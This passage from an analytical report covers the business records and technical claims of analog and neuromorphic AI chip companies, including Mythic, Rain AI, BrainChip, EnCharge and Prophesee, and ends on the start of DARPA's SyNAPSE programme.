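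That 5% includes work that modern AI models need. In a transformer, the attention step multiplies together two sets of numbers that the model has just computed. Neither set is a fixed weight, so a flash-based chip would have to write one of them into its cells each time. Mythic licenses its flash cells from Microchip, which rates them for 100,000 rewrites. At ten rewrites a second, they would reach that limit in under three hours.

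Mythic acquired the digital part of its technology by buying another company. Mythic (2026) announced in May that it had bought Videantis, a company in Hannover that designs digital processors and licenses them to chipmakers. Taylor Wessing (2026), the law firm that advised Mythic in Germany, said Mythic paid in cash and shares but did not give the amount. Videantis had only about 20 people, according to its managing director, Carsten Reuter, but unlike Mythic it had a design that customers were using in volume. Reuter said its most successful product, a rear-view camera processor, was running in over 30 million cars.

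Mythic's homepage now describes its driver-assistance platform as proven on the road, with silicon in 30 million vehicles. That figure reflects sales of digital technology, in chips made by another company, though a reader could easily take it for analog sales.

Mythic had already combined analog and digital circuits on the M1108, where each of the 108 tiles had a small digital processor and a digital vector engine next to its flash array. But the two kinds of circuit suit different manufacturing processes. Microchip's analog flash cells work in 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and it is planning a 22-nanometre version, whereas digital circuits do much better in newer processes. Mythic's next product, Vanguard, therefore uses two separate dies. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* lists a 28-nanometre analog die from GlobalFoundries and a 5-nanometre digital die from TSMC, with the product due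 in 2027.

The analog die will also have 4,096 converters for 30 million cells, or one for about every 7,300 cells. The first-generation chip has nearly 20,000 converters for about 80 million weights, or one for every 4,000 weights. Sharing each converter among more cells could save a good deal of energy if the results stay accurate enough.

It is less clear how Vanguard will run the large language models that Mythic now talks about. If each cell holds one weight, a model with 7 billion parameters would need more than 230 analog dies, and one with a trillion parameters would need about 33,000. Mythic advertises a design that scales from one chiplet to "over 1,024", and 1,024 of these dies would hold about 31 billion weights. Mythic intends a different chip, called Mead, for consumer devices. It is supposed to fit 175 billion parameters on a fingernail-sized piece of silicon by computing inside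 stacked flash memory. Mythic's *New Products* lists Mead as in development.

### The hundredfold target

Ozcelik told the trade publication EE Times that, to compete with Nvidia in data centres, Mythic's advantage "has to be at least one hundred times". Image Sensors World's *Mythic image sensor* (2026) reprints part of the interview.

Mythic's evidence falls well short of showing this for a complete product. The company reports that one multiplication and addition takes 17 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). Counted as two operations, as is usual, that is 118 TOPS per watt, almost exactly the 120 that Mythic quotes for its current architecture. So the 120 is probably the efficiency of the arithmetic alone. At that efficiency, a 25-TOPS chip would draw about 0.2 watts, but the published figure for the M1076 was three to four watts.

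The 5% of the work done digitally also limits the gain. If that work takes 5% of the energy on a GPU, the overall saving cannot exceed 20 times unless the digital processor also uses less energy than the GPU, even if the analog part uses none. For a saving of 100 times, the Videantis processor would have to do its share with a fifth of the energy the GPU needs for it, and the analog part would have to use no energy. The digital work can also take far more than 5% of the energy, as it did in the *SMART-AIMC* design.

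A smaller advantage might still be enough in a drone or a car, where drawing more power reduces battery life or range. Mythic's best-known prospective customer is Honda. In early February 2026, Mythic (2026) announced that Honda's research subsidiary would license its technology and that the two companies would develop a car chip together. Mythic expects prototypes to be in test vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s, with production to follow if trials succeed. It imagines future cars with more than 100,000 TOPS. Even at 120 TOPS per watt, that much computing would draw over 830 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

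Honda (2026) described the project more cautiously, as a way to speed up research. It said it had invested in Mythic to "pay close attention" to its technology and respond flexibly to change. Honda also told WardsAuto that the work was aimed at technologies beyond the car chip it had been planning with the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. These statements suggest that Honda has not committed to using the technology, and it could drop the project without disrupting any car it plans to sell. The licence might bring Mythic some income sooner, but neither company has given an amount.

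Starlight, which is closer to release, is an image sensor with a Mythic chip bonded underneath to improve pictures taken in poor light. Ozcelik said in the EE Times interview that both parts would reach tape-out during 2026, meaning that their finished designs would go to the factory for first manufacture. Together, the sensor and chip should use less than a watt. This seems a better use for analog chips than data centres, because the network is small and runs all the time. Ozcelik also argues that a conventional digital processor would overheat the light-sensitive layer above it.

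The new plan deals with some of the causes of the first failure. Mythic now has a mature digital design, its flash cells come from an established supplier, and Honda may share some of the development work. But the company is also targeting data centres, cars, robots and defence all at once, when it previously struggled to get one small chip into cameras. It also depends on investors' money again until it has a product to sell. At the 2021–22 rate of spending, $125 million would last until about the middle of 2028, not counting the cost of Videantis or of developing a 5-nanometre chip, which is far more expensive than developing a 40-nanometre one. If Vanguard is a year late, Mythic could run out of money again, as it did in November 2022.

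### EnCharge, TetraMem and Sagence

EnCharge is the best-funded of the others. It grew out of Naveen Verma's laboratory at Princeton University, where the US Department of Defense and its research agency DARPA paid for about five years of work. The company operated in secret until December 2022 and announced its EN100 chip in May 2025. Peddie puts its funding at more than $144 million, with no new round announced since February 2025. Some reports give a total of more than $450 million, but Peddie found no company release or official filing to support it.

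The EN100 can load much larger models than Mythic's M1076, which was built for models that fit in its flash cells. It does this with 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which exposes it to the memory bottleneck described earlier. Peddie calculates that even a card with four EN100s could produce at most about 8 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model.

By November 2026, a year and a half after the announcement, EnCharge had not announced any shipments, a price, named customers or a date for general sale. It had filled one early-access programme and opened a second, and Verma said the company was working with defence contractors on battery-powered autonomous systems. Mythic was in a similar position in 2021, with a finished chip, interested testers and no visible revenue. Early access may well lead to orders, but the lack of a price is more worrying, because a buyer can't design a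 chip into a laptop without knowing what it costs.

TetraMem is at an earlier stage and has no known volume sales. It stores weights in resistive memory, whose cells change resistance when a voltage pulse rearranges the material inside them. By October 2026, as Peddie reported, its 22-nanometre MLX200 had passed silicon validation, meaning that manufactured chips had worked as designed. The 12-nanometre MLX300, meant for audio, vision and small language models, had just reached tape-out. It still had to go through validation and customer evaluation, both of which the M1108 completed without becoming a commercial success.

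Sagence, formerly Analog Inference, uses flash cells, as Mythic does. It emerged from secrecy in November 2024 with $58 million in funding and planned to make chips for computer vision first, then for language models. It claimed that its technology would run a 70-billion-parameter model at a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the price of a GPU system. These were projections for a product that did not yet exist, and no sales are known.

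### Syntiant's switch to digital

Syntiant, founded in California in 2017, originally planned an analog chip that would multiply inside flash cells, and people in the industry often mentioned it alongside Mythic. The chips it went on to sell, called Neural Decision Processors, instead do digital arithmetic next to ordinary on-chip memory. They typically detect spoken commands in earphones, phones or remote controls, and use so little power that they can stay on all the time. Syntiant has reported shipping more than 10 million of them.

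Digital was good enough partly because the task is small. A network that recognises a few spoken words can have well under a million weights. These fit in a small digital memory beside the arithmetic circuits, so an analog array would save much less energy. Going digital also meant that Syntiant did not have to calibrate cells that vary and drift. The company's total revenue is now a poor guide to demand for its AI chips, because at the end of 2024 it bought the consumer microphone business of the electronics company Knowles for $150 million.

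Syntiant's sales show that customers will pay for AI chips that use very little power, the market most analog start-ups first aimed at, but so far those customers have bought digital chips. The Videantis designs that Mythic now owns are another example of this.

| Firm | Money raised | Product status, late 2026 | Known sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic | About $303 million | First-generation analog chip available for evaluation; Vanguard due in 2027 | Some M1076 shipments, number and revenue undisclosed; digital Videantis designs in over 25 million chips made by others |
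| EnCharge | More than $144 million | EN100 announced, in early access | None published |
| TetraMem | No reliable total | MLX200 validated; MLX300 at tape-out | None known |
| Sagence | $58 million by November 2024 | Flash-based analog chips announced | None known |
| Syntiant | More than $100 million | Digital chips on sale; original analog design dropped | More than 10 million digital chips |

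## Why did Rain AI fail?

Rain AI began in 2017 with a plan to build an artificial brain out of analog circuits. It raised $53 million but laid off nearly all its employees in June 2025, before it had a product to sell. The immediate cause was the collapse of a $150 million funding round. By then Rain had been working on digital chips for at least a year and a half, so its failure is weak evidence about analog hardware. Its earlier decision to drop the analog design is better evidence, but only about an unusually ambitious kind of analog chip.

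### A brain on a chip

Gordon Wilson, then studying mathematics, started the company with Jack Kendall and Juan Nino after they met at the University of Florida, as Wilson told PeopleReign (2022). They called it Rain Neuromorphics. Wilson became chief executive and Kendall ran the technology.

Rain's first design stored its weights in memristors, adjustable resistive memory cells like TetraMem's. *Rain Neuromorphics*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that backed the company, describes a network of memristors and nanowires with more than ten million spiking neurons per square centimetre. But Wilson told Koetsier in *Building an artificial brain* that random meshes of nanowires were hard to manufacture. Rain then planned to put memristors on top of ordinary silicon circuits, still connecting each neuron to only a few others, as the brain does.

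Rain's plan was more ambitious than Mythic's. Rain wanted to eliminate converters by keeping signals analog from input to output. It also wanted the chip to keep learning after it left the factory so that, in Wilson's example, a robot with a worn joint could learn to move differently.

### How the circuit would learn

Developers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. On an analog chip, the backward pass normally requires a different circuit from the forward pass, and small mismatches between the two circuits build up from layer to layer.

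Kendall, Pantone and colleagues (2020), in *Training End-to-End Analog Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation*, proposed using one circuit for both jobs. Their method came from earlier work by two members of the team, Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio. The chip first applies the input voltages and lets the circuit settle. It then feeds a small current into the output, which pushes the output towards the correct answer, and lets the circuit settle again. For a resistor with conductance g, the effect of a small change in g on the error L is approximately

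∂L/∂g ≈ (V₂² − V₁²) / 2β

where V₁ is the voltage across the resistor before the push, V₂ is the voltage after it, and β sets the strength of the push. The formula becomes exact as β approaches zero.

Suppose two equal resistors connect a 1-volt input to ground, one after the other, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. The output settles at 0.5 volts, but the correct answer is 0.7. A small current then lifts the output to 0.51 volts, so the voltage across the first resistor falls from 0.5 to 0.49 and the voltage across the second rises from 0.5 to 0.51. By the formula, the chip should raise the first resistor's conductance and lower the second's. If it changes each by 5%, the output moves to 0.525 volts, which is closer to 0.7, and the process can repeat. Each adjustment depends only on the voltage across the resistor being adjusted, so the chip doesn't have to send error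 calculations around the network.

Kendall and colleagues proved the formula for a broad class of circuits, but tested it only in simulation. A simulated network with 100 hidden neurons learned to recognise handwritten digits with an error rate of 3.43%, about as good as ordinary software networks of the same size. Simulating ten passes through the training images took a week. The team said the main remaining problem was getting real memristors to change their conductance reliably.

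Currents flow in both directions through this kind of network, so unlike a one-way analog array, it has the physical feedback that matters under IIT.

### The $51 million letter

Sam Altman led Rain's first investment round in 2018. The round raised $5 million, according to Chowdhry's *Rain AI* (2024). Altman personally invested more than $1 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million*, which draws on reporting by Wired. In 2019 OpenAI, with Altman as chief executive, signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips when they became available.

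The letter was nonbinding, and OpenAI never bought any chips. A person with knowledge of the agreement told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information that it depended on a successful pilot. Rain probably never reached a pilot, because its first commercial chip was still in development when the company ran out of money.

The letter helped Rain raise money. According to The Decoder, deal documents from April 2022 cited both the letter and Altman's personal stake as reasons to invest. Neither was good evidence of demand, because the letter didn't oblige OpenAI to buy anything and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stood to gain if Rain did well.

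Those documents concerned a round led by Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Rain Neuromorphics (2022) had put the round at $25 million that February, while The Decoder reports $33 million. The larger figure may include earlier funding, since Wilson told Koetsier that Rain had used $8 million over the previous four years.

In 2022 Rain promised 1,000 times the energy efficiency of existing processors, which Wilson explained as 100 times the speed at a tenth of the power. By December 2023, The Decoder was reporting claims of 100 times the computing power of GPUs and 10,000 times their energy efficiency in training. A chip that met both claims would do the work of a hundred 700-watt GPUs on 7 watts, and the simulation of 100 neurons is no evidence for either claim.

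### The switch to digital

Rain gave up its analog design between February 2022 and December 2023. In its February 2022 announcement, Rain described its chip as "a fully analog neural network" and said it had taped out a working prototype the year before. By December 2023, according to the trade publication DCD, Rain said it was developing digital in-memory computing chips "based on neuromorphic principles". A supplier, Arteris (2024), also described the technology as digital the following month.

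The change may have come early in that period. In *Agents need faster chips*, a Cerebral Valley interview from about early 2025, Rain's head of product, Ross Pantone, said the company settled on "the right recipe" in 2022, raised its money and started several chip projects. Rain was still advertising an analog chip when it announced that funding round, though Pantone didn't mention this.

Rain also lost its largest recent backer, Prosperity7, which the US government forced to sell its stake after a national security review. The Silicon Valley investor Grep VC bought the stake. Rain then reshuffled its leadership in November 2023, and by May 2024 William Passo was chief executive.

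That month Epic Venture Partners announced that it had invested $8.1 million, as part of a planned $25 million extension of the 2022 round. In June, Rain hired Jean-Didier Allegrucci, a chip executive with 17 years at Apple, to run hardware engineering. Allegrucci told Cerebral Valley that the company was "more or less a skeleton crew" when he arrived. By early 2025 Rain had a working digital test chip, Puget Sound, which TSMC had made in a 6-nanometre process. Rain was also planning a commercial chip called Ocean Beach.

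### The search for a buyer

Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* dates the start of Rain's fundraising trouble to February 2025. AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles* reports that Rain had sought $150 million at a valuation of about $600 million, with Altman promoting the round. After the round collapsed, Rain sought a $3 million bridge loan to keep operating. Passo stepped down for personal reasons and Kendall took over.

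OpenAI considered a deal. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Rain that OpenAI didn't want the company's technology but might want its staff. Rain's executives then had to rank every employee in a spreadsheet and describe their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI didn't pursue the hires, and Rain laid off nearly everyone in June 2025. A few months later, OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents for an undisclosed price. Intel hired Allegrucci to lead its AI chip development.

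### Why investors may have said no

Published accounts don't explain why the $150 million round failed. It most likely failed because Rain was asking for almost three times as much as it had previously raised in total, and after nearly eight years it had neither a product nor a committed customer. Its plans had also changed repeatedly.

| Date | Planned product | First sales expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
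| Early 2022 | Analog chip that could learn, for robots and other devices | Full-scale shipping in 2025 | Koetsier |
| December 2023 | Digital in-memory computing chip | October 2024 | DCD |
| May 2024 | Digital chip for drones, phones, VR goggles and robots | 2025 | Chowdhry |
| Early 2025 | Data-centre chip for the largest reasoning models | 2026 | Cerebral Valley |

Rain's final plan put it in direct competition with Nvidia, but its test chip, Puget Sound, supported only part of that plan. Rain had spent years making matrix multiplication more efficient, and Puget Sound showed that its circuits for this worked. But Pantone told Cerebral Valley that memory had become the bottleneck for the largest models, as it is for EnCharge's EN100. Ocean Beach was supposed to remove this bottleneck by connecting memory and computing more closely than GPUs do. Investors would have been paying mainly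 for this closer connection, which Rain had not yet demonstrated in a product.

There is less evidence that the digital circuits were faulty. Synopsys' *AI Everywhere 2024* (2024) reports that Rain made chips that worked on the first attempt, but Synopsys was advertising the design software it had sold to Rain. Ho's lack of interest is some evidence that the technology wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's later purchase of patents is weak evidence either way without a known price, because a company can buy patents cheaply or to avoid lawsuits.

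Losing Prosperity7 probably hurt Rain, since a rich investor that had led one round would have been an obvious source of money for the next. But it doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the collapse. The forced sale transferred shares to another owner without taking money out of Rain. Epic announced its investment after the order, and Rain kept going for another year and a half. Neither Palazzolo nor AIM Research blames the order for the collapse.

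Leadership may have contributed too. Rain had three chief executives in about two years. When the company was already in trouble, an anonymous source described the founders to AIM Research as "good engineers and poor salesmen", though that is one person's opinion. Better salesmen might have won a pilot customer, but Rain would still have had no finished chip to deliver.

Rain's analog period is more relevant to the value of restricted hardware. Nanowire meshes proved impractical, and an early prototype chip had a design error that Wilson described as "very silly" but slow to fix. Rain then dropped memristors as well. Allegrucci later argued that Rain's digital approach could move to each new manufacturing process, while some rivals' methods might not. This suggests that Rain switched partly for manufacturing reasons, which counts against the original design.

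It was a small test, though. The $8 million that Rain spent in its first four years would have covered about two months of Mythic's spending in 2021–22. Rain was also trying to make analog hardware learn, which is much harder than running a trained model, so its failure to do this cheaply is weak evidence about chips like Mythic's. Other researchers are still working on the training method. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) cites Rain's 2020 paper alongside later work that applies the method to oscillators and quantum systems.

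## What have BrainChip and other neuromorphic chip companies sold?

BrainChip, an Australian-listed company, earned about $10.4 million in revenue from the start of 2021 to the middle of 2026, while its accumulated losses reached $230.6 million. The accounts it has to publish are the best evidence in the field. Among its rivals, Innatera and SynSense offer small neuromorphic chips but have no known sales figures. Prophesee sells event-based cameras and has been through insolvency proceedings, and Snap bought GrAI Matter Labs.

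BrainChip's chips are digital, so its losses are evidence about the demand for event-based computing and not about analog circuits.

### How Akida works

Peter van der Made founded BrainChip in 2004 to build brain-like neural networks. He recalls in BrainChip's *Annual General Meeting CEO and Chairman's Address* (2026) that conventional deep learning had taken over the field by 2015, when the company listed on the stock exchange and set out to make a chip. BrainChip decided to combine the two approaches. Its processor design, Akida, runs networks trained by ordinary deep learning but computes them in an event-based way.

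Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next, and many are zero because a common design turns every negative result into zero. Moyer explains in *BrainChip Adds Temporal Networks* that Akida responds only to the nonzero numbers. Suppose a layer produces 1,000 numbers, each of which feeds 100 units in the next layer. A processor that handles every number, including the zeros, does 100,000 multiplications. If 700 of the numbers are zero, Akida does 30,000. Some conventional accelerators can skip zeros too. Akida's messages can also carry small numbers, so an input of 2 takes one message instead of the two spikes in the earlier example.

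Akida can also learn after it leaves the factory, as Rain wanted its analog chip to do, but in a much more limited way. Only the last layer of the network changes, so a doorbell could learn a new voice by adding a unit that responds to it, while the layers that analyse the sound stay the same.

BrainChip calls Akida "fully digital". This makes the design easier to license, because BrainChip can deliver it as code that describes the circuit, and a customer can build that circuit into a larger chip at a factory of its choice. An analog design is much harder to move between factories because it depends on the exact behaviour of its components. The digital design also makes it doubtful that a restriction based on IIT would cover Akida.

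The current chip, the AKD1500, performs 800 billion operations per second on less than 300 milliwatts, according to BrainChip (2025). That is at least 2.7 TOPS per watt, about a third of the figure for the digital Radxa module in the earlier comparison. The ratings may understate Akida's efficiency if they don't account for the operations it skips. The AKD1500 also uses a tenth of the module's power, and 3 watts is too much for a pair of glasses. But the AKD1500's peak rating alone gives customers little reason to switch to an unfamiliar kind of chip.

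### A peak in 2022

BrainChip's revenue has never grown steadily.

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.59 million |
| 2022 | $5.07 million |
| 2023 | $0.23 million |
| 2024 | $0.40 million |
| 2025 | $1.89 million |
| First half of 2026 | $1.22 million |

Licence fees are the most likely explanation for the peak. BrainChip had licensed Akida to two Japanese chipmakers, Renesas in 2020 and MegaChips in 2021. It records most licence income when it hands over the design, so one or two deals can produce a year of high revenue, and revenue then collapses if no new deals follow. Chip sales were too small to replace the lost licence income. Moyer reports that BrainChip was by then selling its first chip only in small quantities, to companies considering a licence.

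A licence is supposed to bring in royalties when the customer sells chips that contain the design, but there is little sign of this. BrainChip recorded no licence revenue in the first half of 2025, more than three years after the MegaChips deal. If either licensee had been selling many chips with Akida inside, some royalties should have appeared by then.

The recovery in 2025 came largely from engineering work. Revenue rose 374% that year, according to BrainChip's *Annual Report 2025*, but 2024 was a very low base and the total was still less than 40% of the 2022 figure. More than half of the 2025 revenue came from development services in the first six months. Customers pay BrainChip's engineers to adapt the technology for a particular project, and the income ends when the project does. Receipts can therefore fall quickly. BrainChip's *Quarterly Activities Report, 4C for the quarter ending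 September 2025* (2025) shows that customers paid the company $1.4 million in one quarter, when engineering work for three of them had boosted receipts, and $0.3 million in the next.

### The first half of 2026

The latest detailed accounts are in BrainChip's *Half-year Report 2026*, which its auditor reviewed but did not fully audit. Half-year revenue rose 19% from a year earlier, to $1.22 million. Licences brought in $614,000, development services $499,000 and products $110,000. If the products were mostly development boards at a few hundred dollars each, BrainChip sold only a few hundred of them.

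About 80% of the revenue came from customers that each accounted for more than a tenth of the total. The licence income came from the Asia-Pacific region, probably from EDGEAI, which wants to put Akida in smart meters, and ASICLAND, which designs custom chips for other companies. The licences are a good sign because they cost BrainChip little to fulfil and could lead to royalties. But income from development services had halved since the first half of 2025, so most of the new licence income made up for that loss.

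BrainChip lost $12.0 million in those six months, almost $10 for every dollar of revenue. It spent $2.6 million on sales and marketing, more than twice its revenue, and doubled its sales and marketing staff from 9 to 18. A small company can't easily sell an unfamiliar chip without people to explain it, so the hiring could be worth the money if the new staff win large orders.

BrainChip's accumulated losses of $230.6 million overstate the cash it has used. Its accounts include a reserve of about $54 million for payments in shares and options, mainly to staff and directors. Even so, shareholders have put in almost $197 million, and the company had $20.3 million in cash left at the end of June.

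At the spending rate of the June quarter, that cash would last 4.3 quarters, until about the end of July 2027. BrainChip's *Quarterly Activities Report and Appendix 4C* for June 2026 estimates 4.4 quarters because it also counts a $665,000 letter of credit as available funding. The letter secures the office lease, so BrainChip couldn't use it to pay engineers.

BrainChip has depended on selling new shares, which has become harder. In late 2025 it raised about $25 million at 17.5 Australian cents a share. It also had an agreement to sell at least A$20 million of shares to the investment firm LDA Capital by the end of June 2026. It didn't sell enough and had to pay a penalty of $689,000, more than its licence revenue for the half-year. LDA sold the last of the shares it held as security at an average of about 12.5 cents each. At that price BrainChip was worth roughly $200 million, about 100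 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were clearly paying for what it might sell later.

Van der Made asked shareholders to be patient and said that Nvidia took 30 years to reach its turning point. The comparison doesn't help BrainChip much, because Nvidia had annual sales of over $150 million within six years of its founding, from graphics chips that customers wanted at the time. Sean Hehir, BrainChip's chief executive, admitted at the same meeting that the company's work "did not consistently translate into the commercial outcomes we expected".

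### Orders, contracts and demonstrations

BrainChip announces partnerships often, and they range from firm orders to a single demonstration. The main ones from 2025 and 2026 are below.

| Partner | Intended use | What BrainChip has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parsons | Defence systems | Initial order for 10,000 AKD1500 chips, under a multi-year supply agreement |
| Nex Novus | Sensor-processing boards | Order for 1,200 AKD1500 chips |
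| EDGEAI | Smart meters and infrastructure | Licence; BrainChip has delivered the design |
| ASICLAND | Custom chips | Licence signed in May 2026 |
| US Air Force Research Laboratory | Radar | $1.8 million research project, with Raytheon as a subcontractor |
| Frontgrade Gaisler | Spacecraft processor | Chip in development, with Swedish public funding |
| Onsor | Glasses for people with epilepsy | Product partnership |
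| Chelpis | Security for industrial robots | Purchase of older AKD1000 chips for testing |
| Arquimea | Drone that spots swimmers in distress | Demonstration |

Parsons, a US defence contractor, is the most important customer, because it has ordered a useful number of chips and negotiated prices for larger quantities. The Nex Novus order is weaker evidence of demand from end users, because Nex Novus's boards seem aimed mainly at developers, who may try the chip without building a product around it.

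Radar suits Akida well because a device in the field has to recognise patterns at once, often on a small battery. The patterns in the Air Force project are micro-Doppler signatures, the small shifts in a radar echo caused by moving parts such as a drone's rotor blades. But the $1.8 million is for research, part of it presumably goes to Raytheon, and the Air Force has not committed to buying any chips. The spacecraft processor is at a similar stage. Sweden's space agency gave that contract to Frontgrade Gaisler, so the award is not revenue for BrainChip, although BrainChip could earn royalties if the chip succeeds.

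The medical project is harder to assess. Onsor, a company in Oman, is developing glasses that record the wearer's brain activity and use an AKD1500 to predict epileptic seizures. Hehir told shareholders in May 2026 that this was Akida "in the field" and that it was over 95% accurate. That figure means little unless we know how often the glasses make a prediction. If they made one every ten minutes for 16 hours and 5% were wrong, the wearer would get nearly five wrong predictions a day. In October, Design & Reuse's *BrainChip Unveils AKD1500 SPI Chip, Bringing Neuromorphic AI to Everyday Edge Devices* quoted Onsor's chief operating officer, who spoke only of helping patients and carers understand brain activity. BrainChip has reported no sales of the glasses.

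Some of the demonstrations are impressive but have little to do with demand. Van der Made described an IBM engineer's project in which an AKD1000 recognised a change in a speaker's voice in 71 microseconds, and repeated the claim that this was 300 times faster than the 20 to 50 milliseconds a retail trader needs to execute a trade. But recognising a voice change and executing a trade are different steps. A trader using the Akida chip would still have to wait for the trade to go through, and would save at most the time another processor would take to recognise the change.

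### Sixty thousand chips

The AKD1500 is the best test so far of whether customers want Akida in quantity. BrainChip launched it for volume production in November 2025, and the first 2,000 chips arrived in the June quarter of 2026. The company expected about 60,000 from the full run by the end of September. That was slightly fewer than planned because the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, was lower than expected, and BrainChip was still investigating why. The chip's circuits are digital and GlobalFoundries makes it in an established 22-nanometre process, so the problem is probably fixable and not a flaw in the chip's basic concept.

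Finding buyers may be harder. Parsons and Nex Novus ordered 11,200 chips between them, and BrainChip planned to set aside more than 2,000 for development boards. That leaves roughly 47,000 chips, over three-quarters of the run, without a publicly announced buyer. BrainChip was manufacturing well ahead of its known orders, though it may have smaller orders that it hasn't announced, and a company that wants customers to design its chip into their products has to hold some stock.

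BrainChip has been inconsistent about when sales began. Hehir told shareholders in May 2026 that the AKD1500 was already a commercial product in volume production. On 30 June, BrainChip (2026) announced that production quantities were shipping to customers while the chip was still going through industrial and military qualification. Four weeks later, the company wrote in its quarterly report that it expected commercial shipments from the second half of the year. Any June shipments were probably small numbers of chips for early customers, since product revenue for the half-year was only $110,000.

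BrainChip has been more cautious in its accounts than in its announcements. It spent almost $2 million developing the AKD1500 in 2025, and could have kept that on its books as an asset if it could show when the chip would earn the money back. Instead, it wrote off the full amount, explaining that management was confident of future benefits but uncertain of their timing.

Even selling the whole run of 60,000 chips would not change BrainChip's finances much. If it made a profit of $10 per chip, it would earn $600,000, which would cover about eight days of operating expenses at the 2026 rate. To break even on chips alone, it would have to sell about 2.7 million a year. A mass-market device could use that many, and in October 2026 BrainChip began selling a version that connects to the simple control chips in watches, doorbells and factory sensors. Defence and space customers are unlikely to buy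 that many, so royalties or consumer products would have to make up most of the difference.

### Sequora

In October 2026 BrainChip launched Sequora, a processor design for running language models on battery-powered devices. Customers must license the design and build it into their own chips, so finished products are probably a year or more away. According to the announcement, *BrainChip Launches Sequora* (Design & Reuse, 2026), Sequora can run models with up to 3 billion parameters.

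Sequora's main attraction is that its memory use doesn't grow as a conversation gets longer. An ordinary transformer stores information about every earlier token, while Sequora runs state-space models, which compress everything so far into a fixed-size summary and update it with each new token. Reading the model's weights is still a bottleneck, as it is for the EN100. With 4-bit weights, a 3-billion-parameter model occupies 1.5 gigabytes, so generating 10 tokens per second requires reading 15 gigabytes per second. That is a lot for an earbud, so the smallest devices will presumably use much smaller models.

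BrainChip calls Akida neuromorphic and event-based, but it describes Sequora simply as an efficient digital AI processor and attributes its efficiency to the structure of the models it runs. A competitor could run the same kind of model on an ordinary digital accelerator. So the company that has worked longest at selling neuromorphic chips is looking for growth partly in a product whose main selling point isn't neuromorphic. The heads of two chip companies, including existing licensee EDGEAI, praised Sequora in the announcement, but neither said their company had licensed it.

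BrainChip, too, is still developing chips. It scheduled the tape-out of its next chip, the AKD2500, for early December 2026 and spent $1.3 million developing it in the first half of the year.

### Innatera and SynSense

Innatera, founded in 2018 by engineers from Delft University of Technology, is more relevant to a hardware restriction because its chips use some analog circuits. It raised about $21 million in a 2024 funding round and launched a microcontroller called Pulsar in 2025. Pulsar combines analog and digital spiking circuits with an ordinary processor and an accelerator for conventional neural networks. The spiking circuits are designed to monitor a sensor continuously on less than a milliwatt and wake the rest of the device only when they detect something, such as a person approaching a doorbell.

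The company has advertised up to 500 times lower energy use than conventional AI processors, but the saving for a complete device would again be much smaller. Innatera markets Pulsar as a mass-market product and has announced sensor makers as partners. No sales volumes are known, so it is unclear how many of those partners have gone beyond testing. Pulsar is still one of the few chips that an analog restriction could take off the market now, though Syntiant's digital chips already do the same job for sound.

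SynSense grew out of research at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, and later moved its headquarters to China. Its best-known chip, Speck, puts an event-based camera and a spiking processor on one piece of silicon, so the camera's signals go straight to the processor. The processor is digital but has no central clock, and its circuits switch only when a signal arrives. SynSense and its research partners have measured a resting power of 0.42 milliwatts, low enough for a small battery to last months if little happens in front of the camera.

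SynSense sells development kits and has announced projects with toy makers and BMW. In 2022, BMW agreed to explore using SynSense's Speck chip in cars, but it is not known to have put the chip in a production car. SynSense also bought iniVation, a Zurich company that makes event-based cameras, which gave it more products to sell, mostly to laboratories and industrial users.

### Prophesee and GrAI Matter Labs

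Prophesee has the clearest record of real products, but they are cameras, not AI processors. Each pixel independently sends a signal only when the brightness it detects changes by a set amount. An ordinary camera with 1,280 by 720 pixels, taking 60 pictures a second, sends 55 million pixel values every second even when nothing in view changes. Prophesee's sensor would send almost nothing until something moved, and would then signal the movement within a fraction of a millisecond. This is useful for counting fast-moving objects, measuring vibrations and tracking eyes. A conventional digital processor usually analyzes the output, although Arquimea's drone used Akida.

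Prophesee, a French company, raised about €127 million between its founding in 2014 and 2022. One of its later investors was Prosperity7, the Aramco fund that also backed Rain. Sony helped develop and manufacture Prophesee's sensor, and several makers of industrial cameras sell products that contain it. Prophesee hoped for much larger sales from phones, where the sensor could help remove blur from photographs, and announced a partnership with Qualcomm in 2023 to pursue them. No phone with the sensor is known to have gone on sale.

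In October 2024 Prophesee entered court-supervised insolvency proceedings in France after failing to raise enough money. It kept operating, replaced its chief executive in 2025 and concentrated on industrial, security and defence customers. Its technology worked and sold, but industrial cameras alone apparently did not bring in enough to support a company built for the phone market.

GrAI Matter Labs, also founded in Paris, made digital event-based processors that transmit only changes, which suits video. The company raised $14 million in 2020 and offered a chip called GrAI VIP for robots and cameras, but it never reported large sales. Snap, which makes the Snapchat app and augmented-reality glasses, later bought the company for an undisclosed price. Glasses need to process video on a tiny battery, so Snap may have wanted the technology as well as the engineers. Snap has not announced a product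 that uses the chip.

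## What came of the government and corporate research programmes?

The large public and corporate research programmes came closer to meeting their own aims than the start-ups did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, got the million-neuron chip it had asked for, and the programmes gave hundreds of researchers brain-like machines to work with. But few products followed. IBM doesn't appear to sell its NorthPole chip, and Intel offers its Loihi chips only for research. The one sizeable business to come out of this work is Sparxity, in Dresden, whose known buyers all depend on public money.

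### A million neurons for DARPA

DARPA began its SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to develop a brain-inspired chip that could recognise objects and control movement, which animals do easily, using much less power than conventional computers. According to DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014), troops had to carry heavy batteries for their electronics, and weight limited the power available to aircraft.

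By 2013 DARPA had awarded IBM and its partners about $53 million, roughly what Rain AI later raised from investors. DARPA also paid other teams, so the whole programme cost more than that.

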